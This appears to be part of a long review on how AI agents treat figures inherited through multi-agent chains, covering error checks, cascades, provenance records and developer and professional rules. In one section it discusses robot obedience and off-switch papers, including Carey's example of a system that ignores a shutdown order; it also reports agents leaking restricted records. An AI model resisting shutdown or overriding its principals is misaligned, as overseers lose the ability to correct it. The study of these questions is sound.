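*SIRIS* (Hwang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can recognise when an error matters. Thirteen frontier models chose between designs for a system that serves language models, using a simulator in which the researchers had altered one calculation. The problems came in pairs. The alteration changed the simulator's predictions in both problems but made the recommended design the wrong choice in only one. A model that always followed the simulator would therefore score 50%, and so would one that always overruled it, even if it chose the correct alternative every time the recommended design was wrong.

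With an unaltered simulator, all but one of the models were nearly perfect. With the altered one, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol came close to that level, while the others scored closer to what they would have got by always following the recommendation. Models that identified the flaw did not always choose correctly, and even the strongest sometimes abandoned a valid recommendation. When Hwang and colleagues asked the models to check again, the strongest restored some of those valid choices, but several others made new errors. An evidence gate should therefore require the agent to show both that the error exists and how much it changes the figure.

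### Checks that help weak agents and hurt strong ones

In the spreadsheet experiment in *When Jev Helps and Hurts*, where a separate component called Jev checked the agents' output, the researchers also had each agent check its own output under the same procedure. This comparison helps to separate the quality of Jev's judgment from the effect of having a check at all:

| Model | No added check | Agent checks itself | Jev checks |
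|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 60.0% | 64.6% | 66.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78.9% | 75.4% | 76.4% |
| DeepSeek-v4.1-flash | 84.3% | 83.6% | 81.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 86.1% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 87.9% | 83.9% | 81.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 89.3% | 87.1% | 84.6% |

Both kinds of check helped GPT-5.4 mini and hurt every other model, so Jev's judgment can't be the whole explanation. The pattern fits the break-even, since GPT-5.4 mini failed 40% of the tasks without a check and so had more errors to repair than the others, which failed between 11% and 21%. But the study doesn't report repairs and corruptions separately, the rates of each probably differ between models, and the smallest changes could be due to chance on 280 tasks.

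Letting an agent recompute its answer may help more than adding a check. On a set of 133 questions about documents, GPT-5.4 mini answered 20 correctly under the basic procedure and 28 when it could recompute its answers with code. Adding a check, by either Jev or the model itself, raised that only to 29.

A check can also do harm by rejecting too much. In *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026), an automatic check fetched each search result twice and withheld it if the two versions differed too much. In tests with a Qwen model, the check let through no corrupted results. But when 30% of results were corrupted, it accepted only about half of them all, so it must have withheld some good ones. The check raised Qwen's scores but lowered those of a Llama model.

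### When an agent departs from a person's orders

The same question of authority arises for robots that take orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who orders an action at each step and a robot that decides whether to obey. Both aim for what is best for the person. The person knows what that is but sometimes gives a poor order, while the robot has to infer the person's preferences from the orders so far.

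If the robot's model is correct, acting on its best estimate of the person's preferences gives results at least as good, on average, as always obeying. The robot can still obey, and it departs from an order only when it expects a better result. Always obeying is the best policy only if the person never gives a poor order. For example, after many orders for black coffee, the robot could treat an order for coffee with salt as a slip.

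The result can reverse if the robot's model is wrong. In simulations, a robot could do worse than a blindly obedient one if its model left out things the person cared about, but it still did better if its model included irrelevant things. The budgeting agent would make the first kind of mistake if it did not know that budgets can include a reserve for unexpected costs and removed the engineer's reserve as an error.

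Milli and colleagues suggest a way to test a robot's model. The robot obeys for an initial period and records how often its own model would have led it to follow a person's first order. If that happens too rarely, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

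One of the result's assumptions fits estimates badly. People may know what they want, but the engineer doesn't know the true cost of the repair in the same way. The result therefore applies more directly to the council's spending limit than to her estimate of 4.0 million.

Carey (2017) points out in a reply, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, that the proof requires the robot's beliefs to be correct, which people can't count on when they need to stop a faulty system. In his example, there is a 10% chance that the system's model of what the person values has a sign error. Half the time the error makes no difference. In the other half, which is 5% of all cases, the system ignores an order to shut down and causes a loss of 50, when the most anyone could gain is 2. The expected result is negative whatever the person orders. A system with a built-in rule to shut down on command has an expected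 result of +0.9 under suitable orders, provided it can't avoid reaching the point where the person can give the command.

Earlier work on the same framework was more optimistic. According to *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), a robot that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to let the person switch it off, as long as the person isn't too irrational. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the remaining dispute over whether it is good or bad that a robot may ignore a mistaken shutdown order. Carey's objection supports a fixed rule that lets the council stop the budgeting agent or restore the engineer's figure, even if the agent is confident that the council is wrong.

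*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the person knows everything the AI knows. If one party knows everything relevant that the other knows, it can decide alone without loss. When each knows something the other doesn't, the AI can be wrong to always defer to the person.

In one example, only the person knows whether a computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the AI knows which system a piece of code works on. Code for the old system gains 3 if run there and loses 1 on the new system. Code for the new system gains 5 if run there and loses 5 on the old system. If the AI always asks before running code, the person does best by approving on the new system and refusing on the old one, and the average gain is 1. If the AI runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code, the average gain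 is 1.75.

The AI does better by acting alone because it can't tell the person which code it has. Garber and colleagues also prove that if one party can communicate everything it has observed, the other can decide alone just as well. That is a good reason to send the engineer the new steel prices rather than act on them, though it assumes that asking her takes no time or effort and that she will reason perfectly from them.

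### The case for deferring by default

Leaving inherited estimates alone unless there is a specific reason to change them makes sense only if most of them are sound. If only 5% of the engineer's figures contain errors, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors but spoils 10% of correct figures will do more harm than good. But the sender that Gong and colleagues used was wrong on 61% of its database queries, and a receiver that deferred by default would have passed most of those errors on.

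The rule also assumes that the receiver can't reliably pick out the estimates that need changing. Ali's reviewers clearly couldn't, and most of the models Hwang and colleagues tested had trouble. But many errors, such as a column that doesn't add up, are easy to check. The two strongest models in the simulator experiment also did well on a harder kind of error, so the assumption is becoming less accurate as models improve.

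The argument also assumes that spoiling a good estimate is at least as bad as missing an error. That is plausible when the estimate is of the repair's cost, but false when it is of the bridge's weight limit.

Those who favor passing an estimate on unchanged can also argue that an error left in place is easier to trace, because the figure still matches the engineer's own records. This is a strong objection to revising the estimate silently, but a much weaker one to revising it openly, which keeps her figure next to the new one. The argument also holds only if someone later in the chain checks the figure.

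Finally, deference keeps responsibility clear, since the engineer can answer for her estimate of 4.0 million but not for a figure she never wrote. But the council also needs an accurate cost. An agent that forwards an obvious error because the figure isn't its own protects the engineer's authority but gives the council the wrong cost.

The argument depends mostly on its premises about how often the sender is wrong and how well the receiver spots errors, and the council can measure both for its own engineer and agent. Where the premises hold, they justify leaving the engineer's figure unchanged by default, unless specific evidence overrides it, but they don't justify a ban on changes. They also give little reason to avoid flagging, which leaves her figure in place.

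### Flagging and its costs

A flag alone can't spoil an estimate, but it fixes an error only if someone acts on it and finds the right answer. In Tanveer's experiment, the self-reviewer rejected 41 wrong answers. The solver changed 32 of them, but only 9 became right.

The solver nevertheless distinguished good advice from bad fairly well, changing its answer after 78% of the justified rejections and only 17% of the mistaken ones. Leaving the decision with the recipient filtered out most of the bad advice, at least with this one solver and these 100 problems.

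False alarms take up the time that people need for real errors. Tanveer also tried gpt-oss-20b, a model from another family, as the reviewer. It rejected 56% of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones, compared with 85% and 35% for the self-reviewer. Suppose two reviewers with these rates flag 100 estimates, of which 10 are wrong:

| | Justified flags | False alarms | Share justified |
|---|---|---|---|
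| Rates of the self-reviewer | 8.5 | 31.5 | 21% |
| Rates of gpt-oss-20b | 5.6 | 1.8 | 76% |

If the engineer has time to follow up ten flags and can't tell which are justified, she will find about two errors with the first reviewer and five or six with the second, so the first is less useful to her even though it catches more errors overall. In the experiment, gpt-oss-20b raised accuracy from 52% to 64% without spoiling any correct answers.

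Asking the same model to look again may only add false alarms. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites Song's earlier experiment, in which a second round of review raised false alarms by 62% and found no more errors, though Song now treats those results with caution. In the new experiment, two reviews by the model that wrote the work found 43% of the planted errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model together found 57%. Some of that gain may come from the other model being a better reviewer.

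A precise flag can also be ignored. Tanveer cites an experiment by Yang and colleagues in which a reviewer's criticism with 86% precision led to worse final answers than a group discussion with 64% precision, because the reviewer's criticism was less likely to change the answer. The budgeting agent's doubt about the bridge could also be ignored if it appears in a footnote that the councillors never read. It is more likely to lead to a correction if the agent sends it to the engineer, with the evidence and the size of the possible error.

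Telling an agent that it can escalate doesn't ensure that it will. Neither of Ali's models escalated in any of their 288 reviews with the new menu. Ali suggested letting a reviewer correct violations that a program can verify and sending other proposed improvements to a person or a more expensive check, but did not test this.

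## What happens over several handoffs

The rules so far cover one agent handling one estimate. In a chain, several agents may apply the same rule to the same estimate, and an adjustment that improves it once can make it worse when later agents repeat it.

Suppose the engineer's estimate passes through three agents before it reaches the council: the budgeting agent, a reviewing agent and the report-writing agent. They run on the same language model and use the same price list, so each guesses 5.0 million. Each gives its own guess a weight of 0.2, which is the best weight for a single receiver whose errors are independent of the engineer's.

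| | Figure sent on (millions) | Weight on the engineer's figure | Weight on the shared guess | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 4.00 | 1 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Budgeting agent | 4.20 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Reviewing agent | 4.36 | 0.640 | 0.360 | 0.232 |
| Report-writing agent | 4.49 | 0.512 | 0.488 | 0.304 |

The first revision helps, the second undoes most of the gain, and the third leaves the council with a worse figure than the engineer's original. After *n* agents, the shared guess has a weight of 1 − 0.8ⁿ, so ten agents would push the figure to 4.89 million, and her inspection would hardly affect it.

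The reviewing agent wrongly treats its guess as independent of the 4.2 million figure it receives. The guess shares a fifth of its error variance with the figure, so the correlation between their errors is 0.45. The figure's typical error is also 0.45 times the guess's. When the correlation equals this ratio, the best weight on the guess is zero, so the agent should pass on 4.2 million unchanged.

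If the three agents had separate evidence and independent errors, the same weights would reduce the mean squared error to 0.148, close to the best possible value of 0.143. Several agents can therefore safely revise one estimate if each adds new evidence, but the reviewing agent can't tell from the number 4.2 whether its own guess does.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Sensor-network engineers call this kind of double counting *data incest*. Hamdi and Krishnamurthy (2013), in *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks*, illustrate it with restaurant reviews. One customer posts a poor rating, which leads a second customer to post a poor rating too. The first customer sees the second rating, takes it as confirmation, and posts another. Readers see three poor ratings, but the third is based partly on the first customer's earlier opinion.

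Double counting causes overconfidence as well as bias. Suppose each of the three agents gives its own guess less weight than the agent before it did, using weights of 1/5, 1/6 and 1/7. These weights would be best if the guesses were independent, and the final figure would then typically be off by 0.38 million. But all three agents make the same guess, so the final figure is typically off by 0.52 million. The council would be told that the estimate is more precise than the engineer's when it is slightly less accurate.

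Hamdi and Krishnamurthy propose that an administrator who knows who influenced whom remove the repeated information before passing the result on. They prove which networks allow an exact correction and give examples of networks that don't. A simple chain with a complete log is easy to correct. If the report-writing agent can see the engineer's 4.0 million and each later change, it can count the shared guess once and return to 4.2 million. The provenance record can therefore help agents avoid unwarranted changes as well as help an auditor detect them.

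### Information cascades

Agents can also make the opposite mistake and stop using their own evidence. In an *information cascade*, earlier decisions outweigh whatever a new agent knows, so it copies them, and later agents learn nothing new from its decision.

Suppose each agent in a chain must recommend whether to close the bridge, and closing it is initially as likely to be right as wrong. Each agent has a separate sensor reading that is right 80% of the time. It sees the earlier recommendations but not the readings behind them, and it follows its own reading when the evidence is evenly balanced. If the first two agents recommend closing the bridge, the odds that closing is right are 16 to 1. A third agent whose reading points the other way lowers them to 4 to 1, so it still recommends closing, and so does every later agent.

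If the first two agents disagree, their evidence cancels out and the next pair starts afresh. A long chain therefore settles on the wrong recommendation with probability 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.64), or about 6%, however many agents join it. Each agent is right to defer given what it can see, but the chain still wastes most of the evidence. A majority vote of 15 readings would be wrong only 0.4% of the time.

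Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025) proved in *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models* that a sequence of AI agents will, with probability 1, end up in such a cascade, making identical decisions after a finite number of steps. In their model, a language model turns a text into a simple signal, and a program uses Bayes' rule to combine the signal with earlier decisions. Letting each agent see the last few agents' signals delays the cascade but doesn't prevent it. In one demonstration, agents running on Mixtral-8x7B judged whether a user was spreading hate speech. Their signals were right 80% of the time, yet one of the two runs shown settled on the wrong answer.

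The proof covers agents that apply Bayes' rule and pass on a choice from a fixed list. An agent that passes on a probability reveals more about its evidence. In the bridge example, the third agent would lower the probability from 94% to 80%, and the fourth could infer that the third had contrary evidence. Cascades are therefore a greater danger for verdicts such as "approved" than for numerical estimates.

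Language models also herd when no program applies Bayes' rule for them. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 168,480 agents based on 13 models recommend songs. Each agent picked four titles from a list of 48 new songs, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some agents saw no one else's recommendations. Others saw how many recommendations each song already had, and some of these also saw the list sorted by popularity.

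When agents could see the counts, every model's recommendations moved away from what its agents chose independently. In 12 of the 13 models, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its independent appeal did, and with the ordered list this was true of all 13. When the agents saw only the counts, their average divergence was about nine times that of people in an earlier experiment, and with the ordered list it was about four times. The agents' cascades were also less likely than people's to correct themselves.

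The comparison with people is rough, because the people listened to different songs and chose which to download. Taste in songs also has no correct answer, so the experiment measures how much choices depend on earlier ones rather than error. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level with the ordered list, so current frontier models may herd even less.

### When everyone passes the figure through

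A council worried about double counting could tell every agent to pass on the engineer's figure unchanged. If the three agents have independent guesses, the figure the council receives has a mean squared error of 0.25, although the agents had enough information to reduce it to 0.143.

The loss can be larger when agents know specific facts. Suppose one agent knows that steel prices have added 0.1 million to the cost, another that a traffic diversion will add the same amount, and a third that a permit will too. Each correction is small compared with the engineer's typical error of 0.5 million, so each agent passes on the estimate of 4.0 million unchanged. The council then receives an estimate that leaves out 0.3 million in known costs.

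Errors accumulate too. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) divides an agent's risk of error into a part from its own reasoning and a part inherited from earlier agents. If each of four agents has a 5% chance of making its own mistake, and no later agent corrects any of the mistakes, the final result is wrong 18.5% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴).

### How an error changes as it travels

*The Hallucination Snowball* measured what happens when a wrong figure enters a chain of four agents that write financial reports. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns these into prose, and a reviewer checks that the report is consistent. Only the researcher sees the filings. All four agents ran on GPT-4o mini.

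The experiment planted 346 errors in the researcher's output for 140 questions. It changed dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15–40%, and percentages by 3–12 points. Two detectors then looked for the errors at each stage. GPT-4o judged whether a claim looked suspicious, without any source documents, and a program compared the numbers with reference values.

| Output of | GPT-4o found | Program found | At least one found |
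|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The largest drop comes when the analyst calculates with the wrong figure. In the paper's example, an inflated cost for Boeing becomes an 8.3% annual increase, then a sentence about "significant cost headwinds", and the reviewer approves the analysis as sound. To find the error then, someone would have to work backwards from the percentage to a figure that may no longer be in the text.

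Some of the fall from 72.0% to 50.9% may have a more harmless cause than errors becoming harder to see. Later agents may have left some errors out of their text, and the percentages still count all 346 errors at every stage. In a second experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 39% of the planted errors were missing from the final report even though nobody had checked for them.

The second experiment compared checking the numbers once at the end with checking them at each of the three handoffs. A program did this by comparing the numbers with reference values. At a handoff, it could also give the next agent the correct value.

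| | No check | Final check only | Check at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors still in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The paper concludes that the timing of verification matters more than whether a system verifies its figures at all. The comparison is too uneven to support that, because the final check could detect an error but had no agent after it to make the correction. A final check that sent the report back to the researcher might have done much better. The result does show that an early check is useful when a later one can't lead to a correction.

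The first check caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three together caught 76.9%. The paper models the checks as successive filters that miss 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3% of errors, and multiplies these rates to predict that 10.6% will survive. But 23.1% got past all three, because the later checks mostly caught errors that the first had already found. Additional checks that miss the same errors add little to the first, as do additional copies of the same guess.

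The lower quality score counts against the checks less than it seems to, because the scorer judged only a report's internal consistency, so a fluent report with a false figure could score well. Only one of the program's 266 interventions rejected a correct value. But in about a third of the interventions, the next agent dropped the false figure without inserting the right one, which left a gap in the report.

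The main limit for the council is that the study's checks had reference values to compare against. The researcher's figures are records, like the invoice total. For the engineer's estimate, a similar program could only confirm that nobody had changed it without logging the change. The study also didn't test errors below about 5%, which would be harder to notice. The agents were older models, and stronger models are better at spotting implausible numbers. Qwen3.5-397B found 87.0% of the errors in the researcher's output, while Llama-3-70B found 51.4%.

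### Predicting a chain from its agents

Testing every possible chain would take too many runs, so it would help to predict a chain's behaviour from tests of individual agents. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called REPA. The researchers run a task twice, with and without a planted error. A language model then scores how much the error changed each agent's input and output, and they use these scores to estimate how strongly each agent passes errors on.

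In a simple chain, REPA multiplies the agents' responses. If three agents pass on 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 of the error they receive, 0.36 of the original error reaches the end. When an error can reach the last agent by several routes, REPA adds the amounts that arrive by each route. The full method uses matrices instead of single numbers, because one kind of error can turn into another on the way.

Yu and colleagues tested REPA with three Qwen models and six arrangements of agents. REPA ranked the conditions by how much they would spread errors, and its rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 with the actual rankings, compared with 0.47 for a simpler method that predicted the final effect directly from the initial error. REPA was less good at predicting the size of the effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.22 to 0.24, only slightly better than the simpler method's 0.25 to 0.26.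 REPA could therefore help a designer decide which agent to fix first, but it doesn't give the probability that the final answer will be wrong.

In the same experiments, shared errors reduced accuracy much more than isolated ones. When every agent that read the common input received the same factual error, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points, because the other agents could often make up for the error.

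An agent's response also depends on what it sees others do. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents that decide whether to share a post after seeing how many of their contacts have shared it. Measurements of a single agent predicted how far posts spread through the network, but only if they accounted for the number of contacts. Testing the budgeting agent without an inherited figure may therefore be a poor way to predict how it will behave in the chain.

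### Influence that fades along the chain

The bridge example assumes that agents keep pulling a figure towards their own view. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) found this pattern in chains of three agents that gave opinions on whether Taiwanese officials should lose their posts in recall votes. One-sided public comments shifted the first agent's opinion by 0.171 on a scale from −1 to +1. The second and third agents saw the same official evidence as the first but not the comments, and the shift shrank to 0.105 at the second agent and 0.078 at the third.

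In 366 of 576 handoffs, the opinion an agent received differed from the one it formed from the evidence alone. On average, the agent moved 24% of the way back to its own opinion, and it moved further when the gap was larger. Agents copied the opinion they received 76% of the time when the sender ran on the same model and 53% when it ran on a different one.

This *re-anchoring* is useful if the first agent was misled. But the engineer's estimate differs from the agents' guesses because she inspected the bridge, and a chain that re-anchors would gradually erase what she learned there. Hsu and colleagues couldn't measure whether the opinions became more accurate, because the question has no agreed answer. They also note that the agents may have been returning to the model's general leaning rather than to the evidence in each case.

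Most of the influence came from the sender's reasons. Later agents moved an average of 0.097 away from their own readings when they received an opinion with reasons, and 0.021 when the reasons were missing. Yet only 4.9% of the first agent's explanations repeated a claim from the comments, so someone reading them usually could not have told where the shift came from.

### Keeping the doubt attached

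A figure can reach the council unchanged and still mislead it if the engineer's doubts get lost. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for cases where a shaky decision looks reliable after a handoff. An agent that prefers contractor A to contractor B by 51% to 49% and one that prefers A by 99% to 1% may both write "choose A", so the next agent can't tell a weak preference from a strong one. In the paper's experiments, adding a signal of uncertainty to the handoff reduced the receivers' overconfidence in every model tested.

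Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, measured how quickly such doubts disappear. In their simulated sales office, a finance manager tentatively supports a discount that the pricing committee hasn't approved. Agents then summarise the discussion, update records and write to the customer. In 137 of 146 cases (93.8%), the first summary misstated how certain the information was. In 38 of 150 runs, the final email misreported whether the discount had been approved or submitted for approval. But later steps kept 60 of the 96 errors that arose at handoffs from reaching the customer.

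Sending a confidence score helps only if the receiver knows which claim it refers to. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) warns that a score can be passed on while its link to a particular claim is lost. For example, "give or take 0.5 million" might describe the bridge repair in the engineer's message but appear beside the total for all roads in the council's report.

A score also leaves out the alternatives. Suppose the sender gives contractor A a 55% chance of being the better choice and contractor B 45%, and the receiver then finds evidence that is twice as likely if B is better. By Bayes' rule, B's probability rises to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.55) = 62%, so the receiver should switch. If the receiver had been given only "A", it couldn't have told whether the new evidence was strong enough to justify switching.

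*LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that passes on several possible answers, the support for each, and part of the sending model's internal state. The receiver updates the support when new evidence arrives. For every combination of four question sets and two models, the system's answers scored higher than those of four other methods, by 0.3 to 12 points on a measure of overlap with the correct answer. In a separate comparison with one of the models, the system corrected more errors than handoffs that contained only probabilities or a short text summary.

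LProp has practical limits. It needs access to a model's internal state, which commercial providers usually don't offer, and its components may need retraining for each model. The experiments used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. People also can't read what the agents exchange, so a council that wants to follow the reasoning would do better with a written list of the main alternatives and their probabilities, even if some information is lost.

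### Checks that nobody does

Adding agents to a chain can make every agent less likely to check. Suppose each of three agents would catch 60% of the engineer's mistakes if it checked. If all three check and their misses are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.4³ = 93.6% of the mistakes, but they catch none if each skips the check because it assumes another agent has done it.

Ma and colleagues call this a "verification vacuum", in which a required check has no clear owner and each agent's record points to somebody else. In their example, a difficult contract passes between procurement, legal and finance until the approval chain signs it, although nobody has done the special review it needed. They include this risk in their classification but did not test it.

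In a related experiment by the same researchers, an employee asked an assistant for information, and the assistant passed the request to a specialist agent with access to confidential records. The specialist could ask what the employee was allowed to see, but it didn't in any of 90 runs, and restricted information reached the employee in 70 of them. The assistant passed on 70 of the specialist's 73 disclosures. When the researchers changed the system to include the employee's permissions with the request, none of 20 new runs leaked anything, and the employee still got an answer each time. They tested this fix on only one model.

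Several approvals can also hide that only one check took place. Ma and colleagues describe three departments that each support a purchase, all citing the same dashboard. The record then lists three independent confirmations. They didn't test this risk either, but it has the same structure as the three agents' shared guess.

### What should travel with an estimate

An agent in the middle of a chain needs more than the figure to decide whether its own view adds anything. For the bridge, a useful record might look like this:

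| Item | Example | What a later agent can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The engineer, after inspecting the bridge | Judge how reliable the estimate is |
| Error range | Typically off by 0.5 million, for this repair only | Choose a suitable weight for its own view |
| Evidence | Inspection report and March steel prices | See whether the estimate already includes a fact |
| Earlier changes | Budgeting agent raised 4.0 to 4.2 million, using a guess of 5.0 million from the shared price list | Avoid adding the same guess again, or restore the original |
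| Checks | A program checked the sum; no one has checked the steel prices | Do the check that is missing |

The software that runs the chain should copy these fields from one handoff to the next. If the agents rewrite them as prose each time, the error range may get lost, as the finance manager's doubts did. The evidence should also cite documents that a later agent can open, because an argument without sources can be influential whether or not it is sound.

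No study described here tested a record with all these parts. Longer handoffs also take more computation to process, and an agent may misuse the information or ignore it. But an agent can't get some decisions right without it. Suppose the last agent receives the engineer's estimate of 4.0 million and three notes, each with a proposed figure of 5.0 million. The best figure is 4.2 million if the notes come from one model using one price list, because they then count as a single guess, and 4.43 million if they come from three independent estimators.

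## Written rules for agents and for professions that rely on others' figures

Even with a complete record of the bridge estimate, the budgeting agent has to decide what to do when something in it looks wrong. AI developers have begun to write rules relevant to this decision. Tax advisers, actuaries and auditors have had such rules for much longer, because much of their work starts from figures other people supply.

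### Claude's constitution

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models and describe how they should behave, generally favors good judgment over fixed rules. It illustrates this with cases close to the budgeting agent's. Someone who asks Claude to improve the flow of an essay probably doesn't want it to change the content. Someone who asks it to fix one bug wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them. By the same reasoning, an agent asked to enter the engineer's 4.0 million in the budget should mention a doubt about the figure without changing it.

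If Claude disagrees with how a user wants a bug fixed, it can voice its concerns but should still try to fix it the user's way. That rule suits the council's spending limit better than the engineer's estimate, because the estimate can be wrong no matter who has authority over the bridge.

Under the constitution, Claude should give weight to instructions from its principals and treat everything else that enters a conversation, such as documents, search results and tool outputs, as information to evaluate. It can reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but it should be more sceptical of an unreliable website. When Claude directs subagents (other agents that do parts of its task), it acts as their principal and should treat what they send back as information, not as instructions.

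This ranking determines whose instructions take priority, not whose figures are accurate. "Put 4.0 million in the budget" is an instruction, while "the repair will cost 4.0 million" is a factual claim. An agent could be right to ignore a command in a subagent's message but believe a figure in the same message.

Askell and colleagues also think fixed rules work better than judgment when the consequences of errors are severe enough to make predictability critical, or when individual judgment may not be robust enough. The second condition seems to apply here, since so many of the models in the experiments on inherited answers gave up correct answers. A fixed rule against silent revision would fit this reasoning, although none of the constitution's examples deals with a forecast passed from one agent to another.

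### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. The company published a new edition on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the edition is meant to help models use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage most relevant to an agent that receives an estimate. According to the passage, a model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in cases nobody anticipated, but one that "privately decides" what a person really wants is substituting its own judgment for theirs. The model should therefore raise overlooked consequences and let the person reconsider, rather than treat its prediction of their eventual decision as one they have already made. OpenAI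 applies the same approach to instructions from developers and the company itself, and wants models to flag disagreements with decisions.

The new edition largely keeps the old chain of command. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) ranked instructions from its own fixed rules down through developers and users, and gave tool outputs no authority by default. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an exception from the same month: a model may give a relevant tool output implicit authority if doing so fits what the user intends and avoids unintended side effects. As with Claude, these levels apply to instructions, so a tool output without authority may still contain the best available estimate.

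Under the 2025 edition, a user instruction that the model suspects is a mistake does not apply, and the model should typically ignore it. If the finance officer writes "enter 40 million" above a list that adds up to 4.0 million, the agent therefore needn't enter 40 million. But the rule doesn't specify which number to enter instead, and an agent that reads it broadly could use it to justify correcting the figure without telling the officer. The 2026 edition puts more weight on checking with the user.

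OpenAI also limits what an agent may do without being asked. Since September 2025, the Model Spec has compared the agent to a consultant with an agreed scope of work, whose actions, subgoals and costs must all be ones the client has explicitly or implicitly accepted. Under the same update, models should prefer reversible actions and disclose irreversible ones. In the 2026 edition, users can explicitly override the rule on side effects, so the council could waive it. That edition also bars a model from getting round a restriction by delegating, so a budgeting agent that may not change the engineer's figure may not ask the report-writing agent to change it.

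Rules on memory also matter here, because an agent that has worked for the council before may remember that the council's last three repairs ran over budget. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that the model should not use remembered information merely because it is available, and should weigh the benefit against risks such as the information being out of date. It should also keep what a user told it separate from what it inferred. So the agent may mention the overruns, but it should not present a figure it inferred from them as one the engineer supplied.

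### Responsibility along a chain

Both documents mostly describe how one model should treat the people and material it deals with. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind address chains of delegation between agents. In their proposal, an agent that delegates part of a task passes on only the permissions that part requires. If agent A delegates to B and B to C, B has to verify C's work and vouch for it to A. A then checks B's work and whether B verified C's.

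They also suggest "liability firebreaks" for long chains, which are points where an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything that happens further down or stop and ask a human for renewed authority. In the bridge example, the budgeting agent would have to answer for its 4.6 million even if the report-writing agent later garbled it.

They also propose that agents delegate a task only if somebody can verify the result, and otherwise split the task until somebody can verify each part. This works for the invoice total and the engineer's arithmetic, but much less well for the repair cost, because dividing a forecast into ten smaller forecasts doesn't make any of them checkable before the work is done. The proposal makes clear who is responsible for a figure, but it contains no rule for choosing between 4.0 and 4.6 million, and nobody has yet shown how well its mechanisms work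 in a large system.

### Tax advisers, actuaries and auditors

Circular 230 contains the US Treasury's rules for lawyers, accountants and others who represent taxpayers before the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Under the 2014 revision, an adviser may generally rely in good faith on information from a client without verifying it, but may not ignore the implications of what the client supplied or what the adviser actually knows. The adviser must make reasonable inquiries if the information appears to be incorrect, incomplete, or inconsistent with an important fact or another factual assumption, even if no one has proved an error.

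The circular doesn't authorize an adviser to replace a client's number. An adviser who learns of an error in a client's filed return must promptly tell the client and explain the consequences. The circular doesn't require the adviser to correct the return or report the error to the IRS. An adviser who can't accept the client's answer can decline to sign.

A separate test applies when a tax adviser relies on another person's advice in giving written tax advice. Reliance is unreasonable if the adviser knows or should know that the other person's advice is unreliable, that the person isn't competent to give it, or that the person has a conflict of interest. The engineer's estimate is closer to this kind of expert advice than to a client's list of expenses.

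Actuaries, who calculate figures such as insurance premiums and pension liabilities, have more freedom. Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 23, which the US Actuarial Standards Board last revised in 2016, places responsibility for the accuracy of data on whoever supplied it. The actuary should still review the data for reasonableness and consistency, unless that is unnecessary or impractical, and make a reasonable effort to find questionable values. If any of these could significantly affect the analysis, the actuary should consider further steps, such as obtaining corrected data. The standard does not require the actuary to audit the data or search for deliberate falsification.

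If the data remain imperfect, the actuary may make adjustments based on judgment and continue. The standard requires the actuary to disclose those adjustments, any reliance on other people's data, and any unresolved doubts that could matter. This rule comes closest to permitting open revision of an inherited figure.

Auditors start from more suspicion and must check an expert's work even when nothing looks wrong. International Standard on Auditing 620 covers experts in other fields whom an auditor engages, such as an engineer who estimates the cost of cleaning up a mine. The auditor must assess the expert's competence and objectivity, then evaluate whether the findings and any important assumptions, methods and source data are reasonable and consistent with other evidence. If the work is inadequate, the auditor either agrees on further work with the expert or carries out additional procedures,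 neither of which involves changing the number in the expert's report.

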